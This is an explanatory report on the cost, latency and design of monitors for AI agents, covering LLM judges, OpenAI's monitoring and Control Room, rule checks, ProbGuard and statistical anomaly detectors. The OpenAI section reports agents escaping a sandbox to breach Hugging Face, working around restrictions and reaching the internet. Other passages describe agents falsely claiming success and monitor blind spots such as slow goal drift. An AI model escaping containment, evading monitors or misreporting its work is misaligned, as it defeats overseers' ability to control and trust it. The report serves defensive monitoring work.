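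The judge can also read the whole prefix once every $m$ steps, which takes $cn(n+m)/(2m)$ tokens in total if $m$ divides $n$. Checking after every tenth step takes 150,000 tokens in the example, but the judge won't see an error made just after one check until the next.

### Prices and prompt caching

In early October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At that rate, the input tokens for the example cost $2.55 if the judge rereads the prefix after every step, and $0.10 if it reads once at the end.

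Prompt caching greatly reduces the first figure. The provider keeps its processed version of a prompt for a short time, and a later request that begins with the same text reuses it at a discount. When a judge rereads a run, everything except the newest step can come from the cache. If cached tokens cost a fraction $r$ of the normal price, the bill is equivalent to

$$c\left[n + r\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\right]$$

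tokens at full price. With $r = 0.1$, the discount on Sonnet 5.5, the example costs as much as 172,500 tokens, or $0.35. Anthropic also adds 25% to the price of text when it first enters the cache. That raises the bill to 185,000 token-equivalents, or $0.37, still about 85% less than without caching.

To get this saving, the operator has to put the judge's instructions and the company's policy first in the prompt, then the steps in order, and any question that changes between checks last. The standard cache also expires after five minutes, so the saving can be lost while the agent waits for a slow test suite or a customer's reply. A one-hour cache doubles the price of newly stored text, whereas the standard cache adds 25%. Using the one-hour cache brings the cost of the example to $0.45.

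A sliding window benefits little from caching, because each prompt starts at a different step. Reading only the last five steps each time therefore costs $0.48, more than the $0.37 for rereading the whole run so far from the cache, and gives the judge less evidence. The window does save money on much longer runs. At 500 steps, it costs about $5, compared with about $26 for cached rereading.

Verdicts add to the bill. At 200 output tokens each, 50 verdicts cost $0.10 and a single verdict costs $0.002.

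| What the judge reads | Input tokens | Input price without caching | Input price with caching | Price of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prefix, after every step | 1,275,000 | $2.55 | $0.37 | $0.10 |
| Last five steps, after every step | 240,000 | $0.48 | Little or no saving | $0.10 |
| Whole prefix, after every tenth step | 150,000 | $0.30 | $0.15 | $0.01 |
| Finished run, once | 50,000 | $0.10 | No saving | $0.002 |

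Anthropic also halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait, so having the judge read the finished run once can cost as little as $0.05. Because batch results can be delayed, this suits a nightly review better than an alarm.

A judge that uses tools is itself an agent, and it costs more than a single reading because each lookup requires another request that includes the run again. In the example, five lookups mean six requests, or about 300,000 input tokens. Caching reduces the price from $0.60 to about $0.18, plus the cost of the tokens the lookups return. That may be a reasonable price for checking the database when a booking is worth several hundred dollars.

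### Does the judge cost more than the agent?

Dubey's claim that judging every step costs more than running the agent is true only for some setups, because the agent's total input also grows with the square of the run's length. At each step, the harness sends the agent all the steps so far.

An agent that runs on Sonnet 5.5 with caching costs about $0.51 over 50 steps ($0.36 for input and $0.15 for output) if it writes 300 of the 1,000 tokens in each step and tool results make up the rest. The table compares this with the price of several judges. It leaves out instructions and tool fees, and assumes that all the models divide the same text into about the same number of tokens.

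| Judge | Price per run | Share of the agent's price |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, finished run once | $0.10 | 20% |
| Haiku 4.5, every step, cached | $0.24 | 46% |
| Sonnet 5.5, every step, cached | $0.47 | 93% |
| Opus 5.5, every step, cached | $0.70 | 137% |
| Sonnet 5.5, every step, cached, 2,000 output tokens per verdict | $1.37 | 270% |
| Fable 5.1, every step, cached | $1.43 | 282% |
| Sonnet 5.5, every step, no caching | $2.65 | 522% |

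When the judge and the agent use the same model and both use caching, they cost about the same. In this example, the judge becomes more expensive than the agent once its verdicts exceed about 275 tokens, and a judge that reasons at length before each verdict easily exceeds that. So Dubey's claim holds if the judge is a larger model, writes more than the agent, or works without caching while the agent has it, but not if the judge is a smaller model or reads less often.

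Larger models are less expensive as judges than their list prices suggest. Fable 5.1 costs five times as much per token as Sonnet 5.5, but using it to reread the run costs only two and a half times as much, because Anthropic charges 2.5% of the normal price for Fable's cached tokens.

### Delay

If a blocking judge takes $d$ seconds per check, it adds $nd$ seconds to a run of $n$ steps. At about 4 seconds per call, as in Advani's false-success study, a 50-step run takes an extra 200 seconds. In the booking example, an agent that makes five tool calls before replying would keep the customer waiting another 20 seconds. The delay is much smaller if the judge blocks only the calls that change something, as Claude Code's auto mode does with riskier calls. Three such calls would add 12 seconds.

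Other measurements are well below 4 seconds. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) timed several judges and a small neural network trained to spot abnormal plans. The last column below multiplies each time by 50 to show the total time if the monitor checked every step of the example.

| Monitor | Where it ran | Time per check | Delay over 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Provider's servers | 557 ms | 28 s |
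| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Provider's servers | 603 ms | 30 s |
| GPT-4o mini | Provider's servers | 735 ms | 37 s |
| Phi-3-mini | A100, a data-centre graphics processor | 892 ms | 45 s |
| Trajectory Guard | T4, a less powerful graphics processor | 32 ms | 1.6 s |
| Trajectory Guard | Ordinary processor | 161 ms | 8 s |

The length of the runs probably explains part of the difference from 4 seconds. Many of the records in *Trajectory Guard* are lists of short commands such as "Check roaming charges", while the false-success study gave its judges whole customer-service conversations. The length of the answer matters more for a judge that reasons, because a model writes its output one token at a time. At 100 tokens per second, a 200-token verdict takes 2 seconds and a 2,000-token verdict takes 20 seconds. Over 50 blocking checks, the longer verdicts would add almost 17 minutes.

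Delay also depends on hardware, and the same small network ran five times faster on the T4 than on an ordinary processor. A model's size alone doesn't predict its delay, since Phi-3-mini took longer than the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. All of these judges are older models, so an operator would need to time a current one on runs of realistic length. Anthropic offers a faster mode for Opus 5.5 at twice the normal price.

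An asynchronous judge adds no waiting time, but the agent keeps working until someone or something stops it. If the agent takes $s$ seconds per step, the number of further steps is roughly

$$\frac{w + d + h}{s},$$

where $w$ is the wait for the judge's next check, $d$ is the time the check takes, and $h$ is the time between the alarm and the end of the run. With a step every 10 seconds, a check after every step and an automatic stop, a 4-second judge can end the run before the agent completes another step. If a person needs ten minutes to respond, the agent takes 60 more steps.

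### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI has published more than most companies about running judges on this scale. Its monitors look for unauthorised or deceptive actions by its own agents, and its reports contain little about loops, early stops or false success. The reports are still useful evidence on cost and delay, because judges looking for those failures have to read the same kinds of records.

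Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes the monitoring system OpenAI was using in March. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, read coding sessions within 30 minutes of their end, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results, and alerted staff to suspicious cases. The system did not cover less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups.

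In five months, the system read tens of millions of trajectories. At $0.10 each, reading ten million would cost $1 million, though OpenAI pays its own computing costs rather than list prices. The judge raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. It raised no alerts of the highest severity on real conversations. It flagged every case that employees had reported, but Tarre notes that OpenAI could not yet say with confidence how many cases the judge missed. Employees may report mainly the obvious cases, so agreement with their reports is weak evidence of high recall.

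OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for very long tasks after the model repeatedly worked around restrictions. By July, OpenAI had a new monitor that could pause a session and ask the user whether to continue. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt users less often. Each unnecessary pause delays the user, and an agent working overnight may sit idle until morning.

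These systems covered 99.9% of one kind of traffic, but not agents running elsewhere. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news article on the company's later account, the incident began in evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour.

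In August, OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing used by the monitored models, though it varies substantially between workloads. This is the best available figure for monitoring at scale, but it applies to a system in which detectors that need little computing check every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful models. It doesn't measure the overhead of having a large judge read every step.

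Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they must pause the activity. An agent that takes a step every 10 seconds could take 360 steps in the hour between detection and the pause.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) describes four layers of monitoring: detectors that read the model's internal activity, a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates what the reviewer flags, and a further automated investigation. Internal coding traffic skips the detectors and goes to the reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reviewer reads the recent conversation at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work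 to free up space in its prompt. Because a turn can last a long time, OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. For other workloads, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the detectors did not flag, so it can find failures they miss.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original incident, which would have left ample time to intervene. But OpenAI ran the replay itself on an incident it already knew about, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check.

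In a September incident, most of the delay came after the monitors raised an alert, so even a much faster judge would have saved at most 15 minutes. A model in training found a route to the internet, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. Business Today reports that someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

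OpenAI responded with Control Room, a central service announced in November. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job has an identifier, which the software running the model checks before it generates more output. Once a monitor or a person orders a job to stop, the service starts refusing the job's requests within 35 seconds, whatever the job's own code does. If Control Room fails, every job stops, including those with nothing wrong.

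### The overhead of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are often cited as evidence of the cost of live monitoring. They detect misuse by screening a model's outputs for breaches of its usage policy, and do not check whether an agent completed its task. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the classifiers at first increased the cost of running the model by more than 20%. Anthropic later cut the overhead from 23% to about 1%. A lightweight check now screens all traffic, and only the few exchanges it finds risky go on to the expensive analysis.

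A monitor for agent failures may not save as much. The 1% figure depends on the lightweight check clearing nearly all traffic. Failed runs are probably much more common than requests for dangerous help, and false success looks like ordinary work, so it would probably have to send a larger share of runs to the expensive judge.

### Logs and reviewers

Storing the records that a monitor checks also costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank would face impractical storage and processing costs if it logged all its agents' model calls, reasoning steps and tool calls. They give no figures, and storage looks affordable for text alone. At four characters per token, the 50,000-token example takes up about 200 kilobytes, so a million such runs need about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

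If the harness saves the full prompt of every model call, it stores the early steps again and again, and the example takes up about 5 megabytes, roughly 25 times as much. Screenshots can add far more, as with the 500-megabyte requests in *OSWorld-Pro*. Size aside, Srikumar and Nguyen point out that one agent's records may be spread across several companies that don't share them, and that the records can contain private data. They suggest recording more detail where the stakes are higher, so that an agent that approves loans leaves a fuller record than one that summarises meetings.

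Searching old records can cost more than keeping them. Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day investigating security breaches by its agents, with 50 petabytes of data to analyse. Even if only a thousandth of that were text for an LLM judge to read, one pass at $2 per million tokens would cost about $25 million. The investigation was exceptional, so its daily cost is a poor guide to the cost of routine monitoring.

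For routine monitoring, the largest expense may be the people who read the alarms. They need to understand the work being monitored as well as the alert. In the bank example, a reviewer has to decide whether an agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory. Srikumar and Nguyen add that 71% of staff in cybersecurity operations centres, who do similar work, experience burnout.

Suppose a reviewer costs $40 an hour and spends ten minutes on each alarm. For the monitor in the earlier precision example, which raised 135 alarms per 1,000 runs, review takes 22.5 hours and costs $900, or $0.90 per run. That is nine times what it costs to have Sonnet 5.5 read each finished run once. If a better judge cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% with the same recall, review would cost about $0.33 per run. The $0.57 saved would more than cover the $0.47 per run for a judge that rereads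 the whole prefix after every step.

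## Rules and checks that need no model

Ordinary code can detect some failures without a language model. It runs in milliseconds, costs almost nothing per run and always gives the same answer for the same record. But it can find only what somebody decided in advance to look for.

### What a trace records

Most of these checks start from a trace, a standard record of how software handled a request. The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes widely used formats for traces. Its *Traces* describes a trace as a set of spans, each covering one unit of work. A span has a name, start and end times, a status and a list of attributes. It also holds the identifiers of its trace and its parent span, so the spans form a tree. In the booking example, the top span would cover the whole run, with a span below it for every call to the model or a tool.

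A span's status is "Error" if the operation failed. Otherwise it usually stays at its default, "Unset", which means the operation finished without an error. If the airline agent confirms Thursday's flight without changing the booking, every span in the run can be "Unset", because each model call and each lookup worked.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets common names for the attributes of an agent's spans, so one rule can work for agents built with different software. The attributes include the type of operation, the model, the type of error, the number of input and output tokens, how many input tokens came from a cache, and why the model stopped writing. These names may still change because the conventions had no official release as of August 21, 2026 (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

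A few lines of code can turn these records into alarms. The thresholds below are only examples.

| Rule | What the code reads | A healthy run that would also set it off |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call lasts over 30 seconds | Start and end times | A slow search at a busy hour |
| Three calls in a row fail | Status and error type | An agent that finds the right payment ID on its fourth try |
| The agent makes the same call ten times | Tool name and arguments | An agent waiting for a payment to clear |
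| The run costs more than $2 | Token counts | An unusually long request |
| The model hits its length limit | The reason it stopped writing | A long answer that lost only its last line |

The rule for repeated calls needs each call's arguments. These are in the chat history, which OpenTelemetry makes an optional attribute, and an operator may leave it out to protect customers' data. Without the arguments, the rule can't distinguish twenty identical searches from twenty searches for different dates. The operator could instead store a hash, a short code computed from the arguments. Matching hashes show that two calls were identical without revealing their contents.

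The cost rule must use the cache token counts. In the earlier example of a 50-step run, pricing every input token at the full rate would make the estimated cost of the agent's input about seven times the actual cost.

Stopping a loop saves money even when the task can no longer succeed. When Dubey added a circuit breaker, a rule that ends a stuck run, all five looping runs ended at step 10 instead of step 30. Stopping that early cuts input tokens by roughly 90%, because an agent rereads its history at every step.

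### Rules that can block an action

Trace rules react to what has already happened. A runtime rule checks an action before the harness carries it out. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. One of their examples concerns an agent that a user has asked to send $100 to Bob:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
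trigger Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is a call to the transfer tool. The condition is true if the recipient is not a family member ("!" means "not"), and the enforcement pauses the run until the user approves the payment. If Bob is the user's son, the money goes through without a prompt, but if he is a new colleague with the same name, the user has to confirm. A rule can also trigger when the agent's surroundings change or it finishes its task. Besides asking the user, the rule can stop the run, carry out a preset action or have the agent's own model reconsider.

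The rule is short because the difficult part is in `is_to_family_member`, a Python function that somebody has to write. If that function compares only first names, the rule allows a payment to the wrong Bob.

Some policies are much easier to check with code than others. For example, an airline's database contains the customer's membership tier and cabin, so a rule can compute the free baggage allowance and block a booking that charges for the wrong number of bags. The airline also requires the customer's agreement before any change, but simple code can't reliably recognise agreement in free text.

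AgentSpec adds very little delay. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Checking its conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for a coding agent, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for a simulated household robot, whose runs lasted 9.82 seconds. The loading and checking times exclude enforcement, which takes far longer if a person has to respond.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules by giving the coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. By their counts, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. They report that the rules intercepted over 90% of unsafe programs. The rate is 91% without two categories in which the agent never produced the fault in question. Most of the remaining misses were in one category, code that can leak secrets through side effects such as its timing. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and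 judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

AgentSpec's rules for a household robot stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while the robot's completion of safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the tests contained. The results therefore show that AgentSpec can stop failures that a rule's author anticipated, but they provide little evidence about failures that nobody anticipated.

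Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules from a tenth of the scenarios. Those rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. For the household robot, the paper reports 95.56% as both the rules' precision and the share of risky cases they stopped, but it gives their recall as 70.96%. If recall has its usual meaning, the rules missed about three in ten dangerous actions. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the configuration files named in the examples, and others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring and so prevented the robot from watering a houseplant.

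If no rule covers an action, the agent carries it out without triggering an alarm. An operator can instead block everything that a rule does not explicitly allow. The researchers' own rule for pouring does this by listing the objects that may get wet, so it also blocks legitimate tasks that involve a harmless object missing from the list.

### Estimating the chance of an unsafe state

Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A rule that triggers at ten minutes acts too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) aims to raise the alarm earlier by estimating how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state.

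An expert first chooses a few true-or-false facts to track. In this example, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each possible combination is a state, and the expert marks the unsafe ones. The software then counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state in recorded runs. The robot was in the kitchen with the stove off in 184 cases, and it turned the stove on next in 31 of them, or about 17%.

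These frequencies define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. If $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, the probability $p(s)$ of never reaching an unsafe state satisfies

$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, p(s'),$$

where $p$ is 0 in an unsafe state and 1 in a state from which the agent can no longer reach one. Suppose that when the stove is on and the robot is elsewhere, the robot returns and turns it off in 60% of steps, stays away within the limit in 30%, and exceeds the limit in 10%. Then $p = 0.6 + 0.3p$, so $p$ is about 0.86. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would intervene while the robot still had time to return.

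Two interventions were tested on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o mini. One stops the run, and the other adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The last two columns compare each setting to having no monitor.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs prevented | Completed tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | – | – |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
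| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

Cancelling runs at random would reduce unsafe runs and completed tasks by the same proportion. Stopping runs on ProbGuard's alarms is only modestly better than that. Issuing a warning instead gives a much better trade-off, because an agent that was doing well can carry on after a false alarm.

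ProbGuard was also tested on Apollo, driving software that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The paper also reports a warning 38.66 seconds ahead, but at a threshold of 0.7, where ProbGuard flagged every safe drive.

Calculating the probability takes about 430 milliseconds, but the software can calculate it in advance for every state. With 32 states, looking up the stored value then takes less than 50 milliseconds. The number of possible states doubles with each added fact, so five facts give up to 32 states and twenty give up to about a million.

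An operator therefore needs both an expert's specification and recorded runs. Describing the household states took about 200 lines of Python. The researchers used 30 runs per task, although they calculate that a formal guarantee of accuracy would require between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks. The specification may also omit an important fact. For example, an airline agent that has tried five wrong payment IDs is in the same state as one that has tried a single wrong ID, unless the expert tracks the number of attempts.

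### Recomputing the agent's answer

Code can also check whether an agent's answer is consistent with what its tools returned. Dubey developed five checks that need neither a model nor an adjustable alarm threshold.

| Check | What the code tests | A failure it would catch in the booking example |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The last step is not empty or a bare tool call | The run ends straight after the flight search |
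| Required calls | The agent made every call the task needs | The agent never called the tool that changes the booking |
| Total | The stated total follows from the tool results | The agent adds up the fares wrongly |
| Figure tracing | Every sum of money comes from a tool result or a calculation on such results | The agent quotes a change fee that it invented |
| Permitted form | Each tool result has a form that the tool can return | The flight search returns garbled text |

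Suppose two passengers want to move from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent looks up their current fares, $185 each, finds Thursday seats at $240 each, and tells the customer that the change costs $150. The code computes 2 × ($240 − $185) = $110 and flags the run because the totals differ. If the agent had itemised the price as $110 plus a $40 change fee, figure tracing would flag the $40, because no tool returned that amount and it doesn't follow from the fares.

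Figure tracing can miss an invented number that happens to match a calculation from real ones. If the search had also listed a seat at $225, its difference from the old fare would be $40, and a check that accepts any difference between two returned figures would pass the invented $40 fee. Neither check can detect a plausible error in the source data. If the search returned Wednesday's fare under Thursday's date, the total would be consistent with the wrong fare. Dubey acknowledges that finding such an error requires an outside reference.

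Dubey wrote the total and required-call checks after inspecting failures in the first set of runs, then collected 120 more runs on new tasks and applied the checks unchanged. The temperature in the table controls how randomly the agent chooses words.

| Runs | Failures caught without the required-call check | Failures caught with it | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, temperature 0.2 | 60% | 96% | 0 of 63 |
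| First set, temperature 0.9 | 65% | 96% | 0 of 38 |
| Later set, new tasks | 54% | 93% | 0 of 64 |

The results on the later set are strong, but Dubey's statistical monitor did worse on the first set at temperature 0.2, with 54% recall and a 17% false-alarm rate. Zero false alarms in 64 healthy runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an operator's runs failed, about half of the alarms would be real.

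Much of the recall depends on the required-call check, which works only if the operator knows in advance which calls a task needs. The tasks in the study had a list of these calls, but at an airline desk they depend on what the customer asks for. The operator could instead base the check on what the agent claims, so that a message confirming a changed flight requires a successful call to the booking tool. This would catch false successes in which the agent never made the call. But the code would have to recognise the claim, and a call that booked the wrong flight would still pass.

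The other checks have narrower uses. In a set of 30 runs, the completion check caught all seven that ended without an answer and raised no false alarms, but it would pass an agent that stops early with a polite closing message. The form check flagged 46% of the runs in which Dubey had corrupted a tool result and none of 1,825 healthy runs. Its alarms almost always came within one step of the fault. It also flagged 44% of injected loops. The loops it flagged must have contained malformed results, because the check examines nothing else, so it would miss an agent that repeats a valid search.

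Checks for invented figures were harder to test because the agents seldom produced them. Only 9 of 175 natural runs contained made-up content. Dubey therefore provoked 26 fabrications, and the checks caught all of them. On the later set, which had no provoked fabrications, the total check caught only 4 of 8.

It is unclear how far these results apply to current agents, because Dubey mostly used small open models on simple tasks with simulated tools. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, failed 110 of 120 tasks. The checks caught every failure, but a company would be unlikely to deploy such an agent. A stronger model probably makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, so a larger share of its failures may be ones that these checks miss. Dubey, the paper's only author, designed the tasks, the checks and the grading, but has published the code and the recorded runs so that others can test the results.

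### Repairing a flagged run

If a check raises an alarm before the customer gets an answer, the agent has time to try again. Dubey took 55 failed runs that the checks had flagged, returned each to the last step where the agent was gathering facts, and let the agent continue from there. The table gives averages over three attempts per run.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered | Model calls per recovery |
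|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% | 14.7 |
| The name of the failed check | 45% | 6.4 |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% | 5.8 |
| The check's finding, with the values | 36% | 8.1 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 |

A second try alone recovered 16% of the runs, and naming the failed check raised this to 45%. After Dubey corrected for testing several methods, only naming the failed check had a statistically significant advantage. More detailed messages did no better, recovering 36%, even though 26 of the 55 contained the correct total. The gap between 45% and 36% is about five runs, so it could be chance.

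Across all 120 runs, including the healthy ones, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run. The repair broke no correct runs because the checks had not flagged any.

Returning to an earlier step restores the conversation but doesn't undo the agent's actions elsewhere. If the airline agent has already charged a card, a second attempt could charge it again. An operator would have to run the checks before any irreversible call, or reverse the charge before retrying. Retrying also doesn't help when the tool is broken, because the tool returns the same bad result. In those cases, Dubey's system escalates the run instead.

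### Checking the system's real state

If an agent tells a customer that it has issued a refund, the most direct test is to look in the payment system for a refund with the right booking number, amount and date. This takes one query, and the agent's wording can't affect the result. It also catches a tool that reports success without saving anything, which a check of the run's record would miss. An AgentSpec rule could trigger the query when the agent finishes, before the customer sees the final message.

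Comparing the database before and after a run can also reveal actions beyond the request. If the customer asked to move one flight and the comparison shows a cancelled return leg, the operator has clear evidence of a failure, provided nobody else changed the booking during the run.

In Advani's results, false success was rare in the one domain where the simulated customer could check the system independently. This suggests that access to the real state matters, but the domains differ in other ways too, so it may not explain the whole difference between them.

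A state check is often strong evidence about whether an action happened, but it can't show whether the action was right, for example whether a customer was entitled to the refund they received. τ-bench settles that question with annotated end states, and Dubey graded runs against answers that the checks never saw. For a live request, the operator has to work out the right answer from the policy and the customer's words, which may again require a person or a language model.

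Often the monitor has no state to query. A research summary or a piece of advice changes no database, and an airline's refund may go through a card company whose records the airline can't read. The refund may also take days to appear, so a query made too early would flag a correctly issued refund as failed.

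## Statistical monitors trained on recorded runs

A statistical monitor turns each step of a run into numbers and compares them with patterns learned from earlier runs. Nobody has to describe the failures in advance, so it can catch a problem that no rule covers. It can also score a step without calling a large language model. Its performance depends heavily on the runs used to train it.

A one-class monitor learns only from healthy runs and raises an alarm when the current run looks unlike them. An outcome-supervised monitor learns from runs labelled as successes or failures, and it flags runs that look like past failures. Suppose the airline agent starts checking the weather before each rebooking, which is harmless. A one-class monitor may well raise an alarm. An outcome-supervised monitor would learn not to flag the change once enough of these runs had succeeded, but it might miss a kind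 of failure that was absent from its training data.

One-class training needs less data than outcome supervision, but someone has to confirm that the runs are healthy, because the monitor will treat any false successes in the training set as normal. Dubey gives 15 healthy runs as the minimum, though 15 runs are too few to accurately set a threshold for 5% false alarms, because 5% of 15 is less than one run. Outcome-supervised monitors also need failed runs, and usually many more runs overall. The ones described below were trained on between 813 and about 24,000 runs. Nobody has to mark the step where a run went wrong, only whether the run succeeded, and many companies already log whether a customer's case was resolved.

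### A one-class monitor, step by step

Dubey's monitor, which the deterministic checks outperformed, describes each step with a telemetry vector

$$x_t = [e_t;\, u_t;\, m_t].$$

In the basic version, $x_t$ has 43 entries. The 32 in $e_t$ come from the three-character sequences in the step's text, the four in $u_t$ summarise the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, and $m_t$ records the type of action, the time taken, the length of the output and any error. Computing $e_t$ requires no language model, but it captures spelling more than meaning, so "refund issued" and "money returned" get quite different values of $e_t$.

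The monitor then predicts the next step's vector. It uses an echo-state network, a recurrent network with random internal connections that training leaves unchanged:

$$h_t = (1-\alpha)h_{t-1} + \alpha\tanh(Wh_{t-1} + W_{\text{in}}x_t), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = A[h_t;\, x_t;\, 1].$$

Here $h_t$ is a memory of the run so far, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly new steps replace old ones. Training fits only $A$, using a form of linear regression on healthy runs. This takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional recurrent network.

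The surprise at a step is the gap between the prediction and what happened. For each entry $d$ of the vector, the monitor divides the error by its usual size in healthy runs, $\sigma_d$, and squares the result. It takes the largest value and averages it over $K$ random networks:

$$q_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_d\left(\frac{\hat{x}_{t,d}^{(k)} - x_{t,d}}{\sigma_d}\right)^2.$$

A threshold on $q_t$ alone would catch sudden changes, but an agent that drifts slowly may never take a very surprising step. The monitor therefore keeps a running sum,

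$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa),$$

where $z_t$ is the surprise on a standardised scale, with 0 typical of healthy runs, and $\kappa$ is an allowance subtracted at every step. The invented runs below use $\kappa = 0.5$ and an alarm threshold of 3. In the drifting run, the airline agent gradually moves from flights to hotels.

| Step | Healthy run, $z_t$ | Healthy run, $S_t$ | Drifting run, $z_t$ | Drifting run, $S_t$ |
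|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

The most surprising single step, at 1.7, is in the healthy run, so any single-step threshold low enough to catch the drift would also flag it. The running sum separates the two runs, because the healthy run's sum falls back to zero while the drifting run's sum passes 3 at step 5.

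But if the drift were slow enough to keep $z_t$ at 0.4, below the allowance, the sum would stay at zero for the whole run. Dubey found that no monitor of this kind in the study detected slow goal drift, while most abrupt changes of goal set off an alarm.

The monitor keeps separate sums for text, word probabilities and action data, and uses the largest, because averaging them could hide a change in just one. It sets the threshold so that only 5% of healthy runs held back from training exceed it at any point.

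Scoring a step takes about 200 microseconds, and preparing the telemetry takes a median of 674 microseconds, so monitoring a typical step takes less than a millisecond. For the slowest 5% of steps, preparing the telemetry alone takes more than a millisecond, but monitoring even these steps is thousands of times faster than a 4-second call to a judge.

### Results by type of failure

Dubey tested the monitor on nine sets of real agent runs, where most of the failures came from injected faults. The table gives the monitor's recall with its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate.

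| Failure | Recall across the sets |
|---|---|
| Loop | 48–100% |
| Cascade of tool errors | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine sets |
| Abrupt goal drift | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Malformed tool result | 5–50% |
| Wrong document returned | 0–20% |

Telemetry directly records the changes in agent behavior caused by loops and repeated tool errors, but a wrong document may show up only in the content. When Dubey added nine measurements of content, such as how well a result matches the query, recall on corrupted results rose from 27% to 58% across ten datasets. The measurements had no effect in software where the corruption never reached the recorded text.

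The monitor showed a similar pattern on runs from an outside benchmark, ATBench. It caught 51% of the runs in which an agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4% of those in which the problem was inaccurate information.

Removing the word probabilities did not change the AUROC in any of the four datasets that had them, so an operator can use the monitor with a provider that doesn't disclose them.

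### Changing the model, and running out of steps

The healthy runs used for training must come from the same setup as the runs being monitored. Dubey trained the monitor on healthy runs from an agent that used Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to one that used Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tools, tasks and injected faults. The AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. Retraining on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. An operator who upgrades the agent's model therefore needs to retrain the monitor on new healthy runs before relying on its alarms. Fitting the monitor takes seconds, but collecting and checking the runs may take much longer.

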